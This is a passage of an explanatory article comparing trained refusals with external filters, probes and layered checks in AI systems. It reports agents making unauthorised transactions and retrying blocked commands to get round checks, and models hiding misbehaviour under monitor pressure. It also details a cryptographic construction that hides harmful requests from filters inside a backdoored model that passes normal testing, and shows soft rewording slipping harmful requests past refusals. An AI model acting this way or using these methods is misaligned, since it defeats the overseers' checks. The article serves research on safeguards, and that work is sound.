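which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, n is 55 and the ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16.

Whoever made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know p and q. They replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40, which is 24, and 2²⁴ also leaves a remainder of 16. The saving is trivial here, but when t is a billion and the primes are hundreds of digits long, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications instead of a billion. Cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that nobody can speed up the slow route much without knowing p and q, even with many computers working in parallel.

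The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt.

1. G′ makes a puzzle and encrypts the harmful request with a key derived from the solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits.
2. G writes text by drawing random numbers, as language models do. G′ uses G's probabilities but replaces the random numbers with its own string, so its text looks just like G's.
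3. M′ knows G's probabilities and works backwards from the words to the string. If two words each had a probability of one half, for example, the choice between them reveals one binary digit.
4. M′ solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the string from ordinary randomness.

M′ behaves exactly like an ordinary model on almost all innocent prompts, so an operator who tests it with normal requests is very unlikely to discover the problem.

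Ball and colleagues prove related results for other filters. In the table, "practical" means polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a program whose running time stays manageable as its task grows.

| What the filter reads | Filters that fail | What else the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompt | All practical filters | The attacker and the model share a secret key, and functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
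| Prompt | All practical filters | The model has a public key that the attacker uses, and public-key encryption is secure |
| Prompt and answer | All practical filters, even those slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that the filter has no way to look up |

They conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee its safety, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement.

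### How far the theorem applies to real checks

The theorem proves only that filtering fails for some models. M′ searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, which an ordinary chatbot would do only if someone had built it to. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ is contrived, but point out that cryptographic weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter is perfect, but operators can't use it to estimate how often a guard will miss attacks on a normal model.

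The formal theorem also requires a very large speed gap. It covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is some power below 1. If ε were one half and the puzzle took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than roughly a thousand steps. It doesn't clearly cover a guard with a tenth or a third of the model's compute.

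A guard with as much compute as the model could solve the puzzle, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Ball and colleagues reply that the operator could then use the guard in place of the model, and would still have to align the guard. That objection is strong if the model comes from someone the operator distrusts, but weaker for a developer that trains both, because the guard only has to judge requests and may make different mistakes. If an attacker has planted a secret key in the model, though, even a very large guard that reads only prompts will fail.

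Probes are outside the theorem because they read the model's internal calculations. M′ has to decrypt the hidden request before it can carry it out, so the request must appear in usable form somewhere in those calculations. A probe could therefore detect it with little extra computation once the model has done the heavy work of decrypting it, but detection isn't guaranteed. A probe such as Google's, which reads one middle layer while the model processes the prompt, might act before the decryption is complete, and whoever built M′ might also have disguised its activations. Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer and continues during the answer, would have a better chance of detecting the request.

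Checks on the answer are also stronger than the table may suggest. If M′ responds to a disguised prompt with readable instructions for making a nerve agent, an output check can detect them without decrypting anything. The result for answers matters when the harm itself is hard to recognise, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

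### Policies that no program can decide

Ball and colleagues limit the filter's computing time, but no guard can perfectly enforce some policies, however long it runs. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect guard exists only if the policy is decidable, which means that some program always finishes and correctly determines whether a text breaks it. A ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable, unlike a ban on a list of phrases.

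A program could run a second program and delete the user's files if the second one ever finishes. Deciding whether the combination is harmful means deciding whether the second program finishes, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to the proof that no single method can do this for all programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for guardrails between an AI agent and a computer, and adds that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous program.

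For an undecidable policy, any guard will misjudge infinitely many texts, but nearly all of them may be texts that nobody will ever write. If a guard had the right verdict for a finite set of texts that makes up 99.99% of traffic, and blocked everything else, it would never miss a harmful text and would wrongly block at most 0.01% of traffic. Real models also have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it.

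A guard with a low average error can still allow large losses if attackers choose the inputs. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least the product of the share of uses that are attacks, the share of attacks that succeed, and the smallest loss from a successful attack. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed and each success does at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, however accurate the guard is on ordinary traffic. They recommend that rules for AI systems state a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker, instead of requiring that a system never produce harmful text.

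Perfect enforcement is possible for actions that software can observe and stop. No one can always predict from a program's code whether it will ever make a forbidden payment, but a monitor can wait until the program tries and then block the payment. But when the harm lies in the meaning of a text, the monitor has to judge the text before releasing it, as a guard does.

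## Using trained refusals and separate checks together

The best argument for putting safety inside the model is that the model can improve the text it writes, while a separate check can only release or withhold it. The model also processes the whole conversation, including documents and system prompts that a check may not receive. It can answer the harmless part of a request and explain why it left out the rest. For example, someone who asks how car thieves work can get an overview of the common methods, which is enough to choose a better lock.

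### Training a model to give the safe part of an answer

OpenAI calls such responses safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to give them. OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge the user's intent, then comply or refuse. In one example, o3 received two requests for the same electrical specifications for igniting a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when given the first prompt, but it referred the user to safety standards and offered a circuit model without numbers.

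The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives each prompt together with OpenAI's safety policy. It chooses between a full answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and response from the prompt alone. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

r = h × s

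where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of the policy has s = 0, and a borderline one has a value in between. Indirect help, such as a safer alternative, also counts towards h. The scores below are invented.

| Response to a dangerous question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
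| General explanation and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| One-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a response with a serious violation scores low however helpful it is, and a bare refusal also scores low. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the policy still requires the model to refuse, even if the request is for general information.

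Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but GPT-5 was also newer and more capable. A fairer comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions made the model safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark.

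Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with these results. They compared the same two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. The remaining failures also seem milder. On a set of 620 biology prompts, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

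OpenAI has since extended the approach to agents, and its tests of GPT-6 Astra score the agent's actions as well as its final reply. On dual-use biology prompts, OpenAI reports a safe response rate of 97.0% for Astra and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a smaller change, keeping the boundary between answering and refusing but steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

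A safe completion is still sampled text, so it can vary between runs, and a jailbreak can change what the model writes. Large developers therefore add separate checks.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests, and a separate check also misses 5%. The share that gets past both is 5% multiplied by the check's miss rate on the requests the model failed to refuse.

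| Share of the model's misses that the check also misses | Share that gets through both | Out of 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.25% | 25 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 5% | 500 |

The second layer can therefore reduce failures twentyfold or do nothing at all, with the same error rate when tested alone.

Two layers that work in completely different ways can still miss the same requests, because some requests are harder for both. Suppose one harmful request in ten is well disguised, and each layer independently misses half of the disguised requests and catches all the others. Each layer then misses 5% of harmful requests, and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, get through both. That is ten times the 0.25% expected if the layers' errors were independent across all harmful requests.

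*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven defences against jailbreaks. It measured how closely attack successes matched between two systems, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Two runs against the same undefended model scored 0.62, and no pair of defences scored clearly higher. For pairs that didn't include a guard, 71% of the association disappeared after controlling for how easily each request succeeded without any defence. The defences were not independent, but there was no sign that particular pairs shared a special weakness.

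Overlap does, however, reduce false positives. If each of two layers blocks 2% of harmless requests, together they block 2% when their errors coincide and almost 4% when the errors are independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also tested a full stack of defences and measured a false refusal rate of 83%, compared with the 60% predicted from tests of each defence alone. More attacks also got through than predicted, so developers need to test the assembled system.

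### Checks that catch what the model already refuses

The most important overlap is between the check and the model it protects. Karne measured it in September 2026 with 647 harmful requests from three standard test sets. A language model wrote soft, direct and blunt versions of each request. The same model and a second one then checked that the versions had the same aim and level of detail, and two people confirmed this for nearly all of a sample of 100.

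Karne then sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma 4 31B and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the soft ones. For 344 requests, Gemma refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer one. Two automated graders agreed that Gemma had given at least one harmful answer to 297 of these. They judged each answer against the original request, so these were not cases where softer wording had made the request harmless.

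The table shows how well seven checks performed, each at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless messages. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples.

| Check | Flipped requests missed, of 344 | Soft requests flagged that Gemma refused | Soft requests flagged that Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 153 | 63% | 55% |
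| WildGuard | 177 | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 245 | 55% | 26% |
| Attention probe | 259 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 66% | 24% |
| Linear probe | 270 | 67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 26% | 4% |

Every check did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, and the probes had some of the widest gaps. If the linear probe's errors had been independent of Gemma's, about 30% of the soft requests would have got past both, but about 42% did.

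A check adds protection only when it stops a request the model would have answered, so a developer should report its catch rate on those requests separately. A high catch rate on a standard test can hide a low one on these requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, but Gemma refused all but 12 of them without help, and Llama Guard flagged only 6 of those 12. Of the 340 soft requests that Gemma answered, Llama Guard flagged about 14. Measuring this rate requires sampling the model's responses first, and a different model will answer a different set of requests. With Qwen3-32B as the protected model, 470 requests flipped and the best guard missed 195 of them.

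Karne thinks this happens because models and guards both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's activations differ between soft and blunt versions of a request, then added the average difference to its activations while it processed other soft requests. The text didn't change, but the share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised it to 96%, and a random change of the same size had no effect, so the guard was reacting largely to tone.

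Training can weaken this habit. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several sets of examples and tested it on new requests.

| Added training examples | Soft harmful requests caught | Soft harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
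| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words* | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

*This version also had a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text.

Because only the harmful examples used soft wording, the guard learned to treat soft wording as suspicious. Adding harmless examples in the same style mostly fixed this, but the guard still flagged more requests with alarming words than it had before training.

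All seven checks read only the request. A check on the answer could still stop harmful instructions, however politely the user asked for them, and the large developers' systems include such checks. The requests were single messages in English. Karne dropped 29 requests that the rewriting model refused to handle, most of them about biology, so the study provides little evidence about the requests that worry developers most.

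### Whether different checks make different errors

Combining the checks helped very little in Karne's study. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the flipped requests when a flag from either was enough. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless messages, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne raised the thresholds so that the pair flagged 1% of harmless messages, it missed 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven checks together missed 184.

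Most of this loss came from the stricter thresholds that each check needed to keep the total at 1%. Karne attributes it to a blind spot that the checks share, but that explains only part of it. The best pair missed 163 of the flipped requests and would have missed 149 if its errors had been independent. No pair's misses were more than about 13% above the number expected from independent errors. The checks also share a blind spot with Gemma, which is a much bigger problem.

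Cunningham and colleagues report the more hopeful finding that a probe and an external classifier made partly different errors, and that averaging their scores improved performance. Karne's data partly fit this. Averaging the rankings of Qwen3Guard and the linear probe left 225 misses, compared with 245 and 270 for the two separately. However, averaging the two probes helped about as much, so the gain may come from averaging itself rather than from combining different kinds of check. Cunningham and colleagues also scored whole exchanges, while Karne's checks scored only requests. The studies are compatible if an answer contains signs of harm that a soft request lacks.

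Developers can try to keep trained refusals and separate checks from making the same errors. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason, though it hasn't published how much their errors overlap.

### Boundary Guidance: training the model with its filter

Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, is for systems in which a filter checks the model's finished answers. It uses the filter's scores to train the model to write answers that the filter can classify with confidence. The filter is most likely to be wrong about answers that score close to its threshold. For example, a partial answer about toxins may look enough like a harmful one to score close to the threshold.

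Let t be the probability that an answer is unsafe and u its benefit to the user. If an unsafe answer costs society 1 and blocking a safe answer costs the user λ, the expected value is u − t when the system shows the answer and −λ(1 − t) when it blocks it. Both get worse as t approaches the threshold. The reward in their main experiment is

R = u − t if t < 0.5, and R = u + t if t ≥ 0.5

This table uses u = 0.5, λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

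| Filter's score t | Result | Expected value | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Shown | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | Shown | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | Blocked | −0.45 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | Blocked | −0.05 | 1.45 |

Ball and Haupt describe the reward as matching the expected value up to constants, but the constant applies only to blocked answers. An obviously harmful answer therefore gets a higher reward than an obviously safe one with the same u. The trained models didn't become more harmful, presumably because the helpfulness score and a penalty for drifting from the original model outweighed this incentive.

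Four models were trained with Llama Guard 2 as the filter, using 7,880 prompts that included jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary requests. GPT-4.1 then judged the output of the whole system on 1,000 new prompts, scoring helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
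| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly for the smallest Qwen model and for Gemma, but the changes for the other two models could be due to chance. Ball and Haupt interpret the results as fewer false negatives and fewer false positives, but they didn't count either type of error. The scores could also improve because the model writes better answers, even if the filter is wrong just as often. Training responses were at most 96 tokens long, so the method may work differently on longer answers.

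In one variation, the filter's score was the only reward. The smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40, while the three larger models did about as well as before. In another, the reward encouraged the models to make their answers to unsafe prompts more blatantly harmful, so that the filter would catch them more easily. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's answers instead of 33, but it missed enough harmful ones that average harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

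A subtler risk is that the model learns to satisfy the filter instead of becoming safer. A harmful answer earns the same reward as a safe one if the filter scores both at 0.05, so training can favour wording that the filter does not recognise as harmful. The filter would then miss the same cases as the model and add little protection. Ball and Haupt cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which too much training pressure from a monitor could lead a model to hide its misbehaviour. GPT-4.1's scores suggest that this did not happen on a large scale here, but the experiment did not test for it directly. A developer who uses this method should keep at least one check out of the training and use it to look for harmful answers that the filter now passes.

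### Which arrangement suits which use

| Use | Main safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models with open weights | Trained refusals | Whoever runs the model can leave out a separate check |
| Consumer chat | Safe completions, with checks for the worst content | Many sensitive questions deserve a partial answer |
| Dangerous specialist knowledge | Strict separate checks and verified access | One detailed answer may do great harm |
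| Agents that act | Permission checks, with a model to judge the remaining actions | Software can stop an action before it happens |

**Open weights.** Trained refusals come with the model, so they protect ordinary users who download it without adding safeguards of their own. However, anyone who wants to remove these refusals can do so with little effort. A company that hosts an open model can add a guard to its own service, but the guard doesn't affect other copies. If a model has knowledge that could help cause a catastrophe, neither safeguard makes its weights safe to publish.

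In consumer chat, a person in distress may reveal the danger only gradually, over many messages. The model can respond with care, whereas a check that blocks the conversation leaves the person without a response. Separate components can also help without blocking. OpenAI has one that combines safety signals from several conversations, and tests Astra's responses to self-harm and violence with and without it.

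For dangerous specialist knowledge, a developer may accept many false positives among the general public if verified professionals have another way to get access. Under normal access, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a vulnerability. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Safe completions are less suitable as the main safeguard here, because a user can ask for many parts that each look harmless and then combine them.

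OpenAI tested its models as agents in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unauthorised transaction rate of 38.0%, and instructions on when to ask the user for approval reduced it to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Better training and better instructions both helped, but 4.3% is still far too high for an agent with access to a company's bank account. A payment rule in code would enforce its limits whatever the model proposed.

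Rules alone miss many harmful actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a layer of fixed rules for agents had a miss rate of 52.9% on an outside test set, while three language models used as judges were 83.6 to 85.2% accurate. A model-based check can catch some of what the rules miss, but it can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitors may pause long-running tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

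The agent's training still matters after a separate check has blocked an action, because the agent may try to get round the block. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, while Astra never did.
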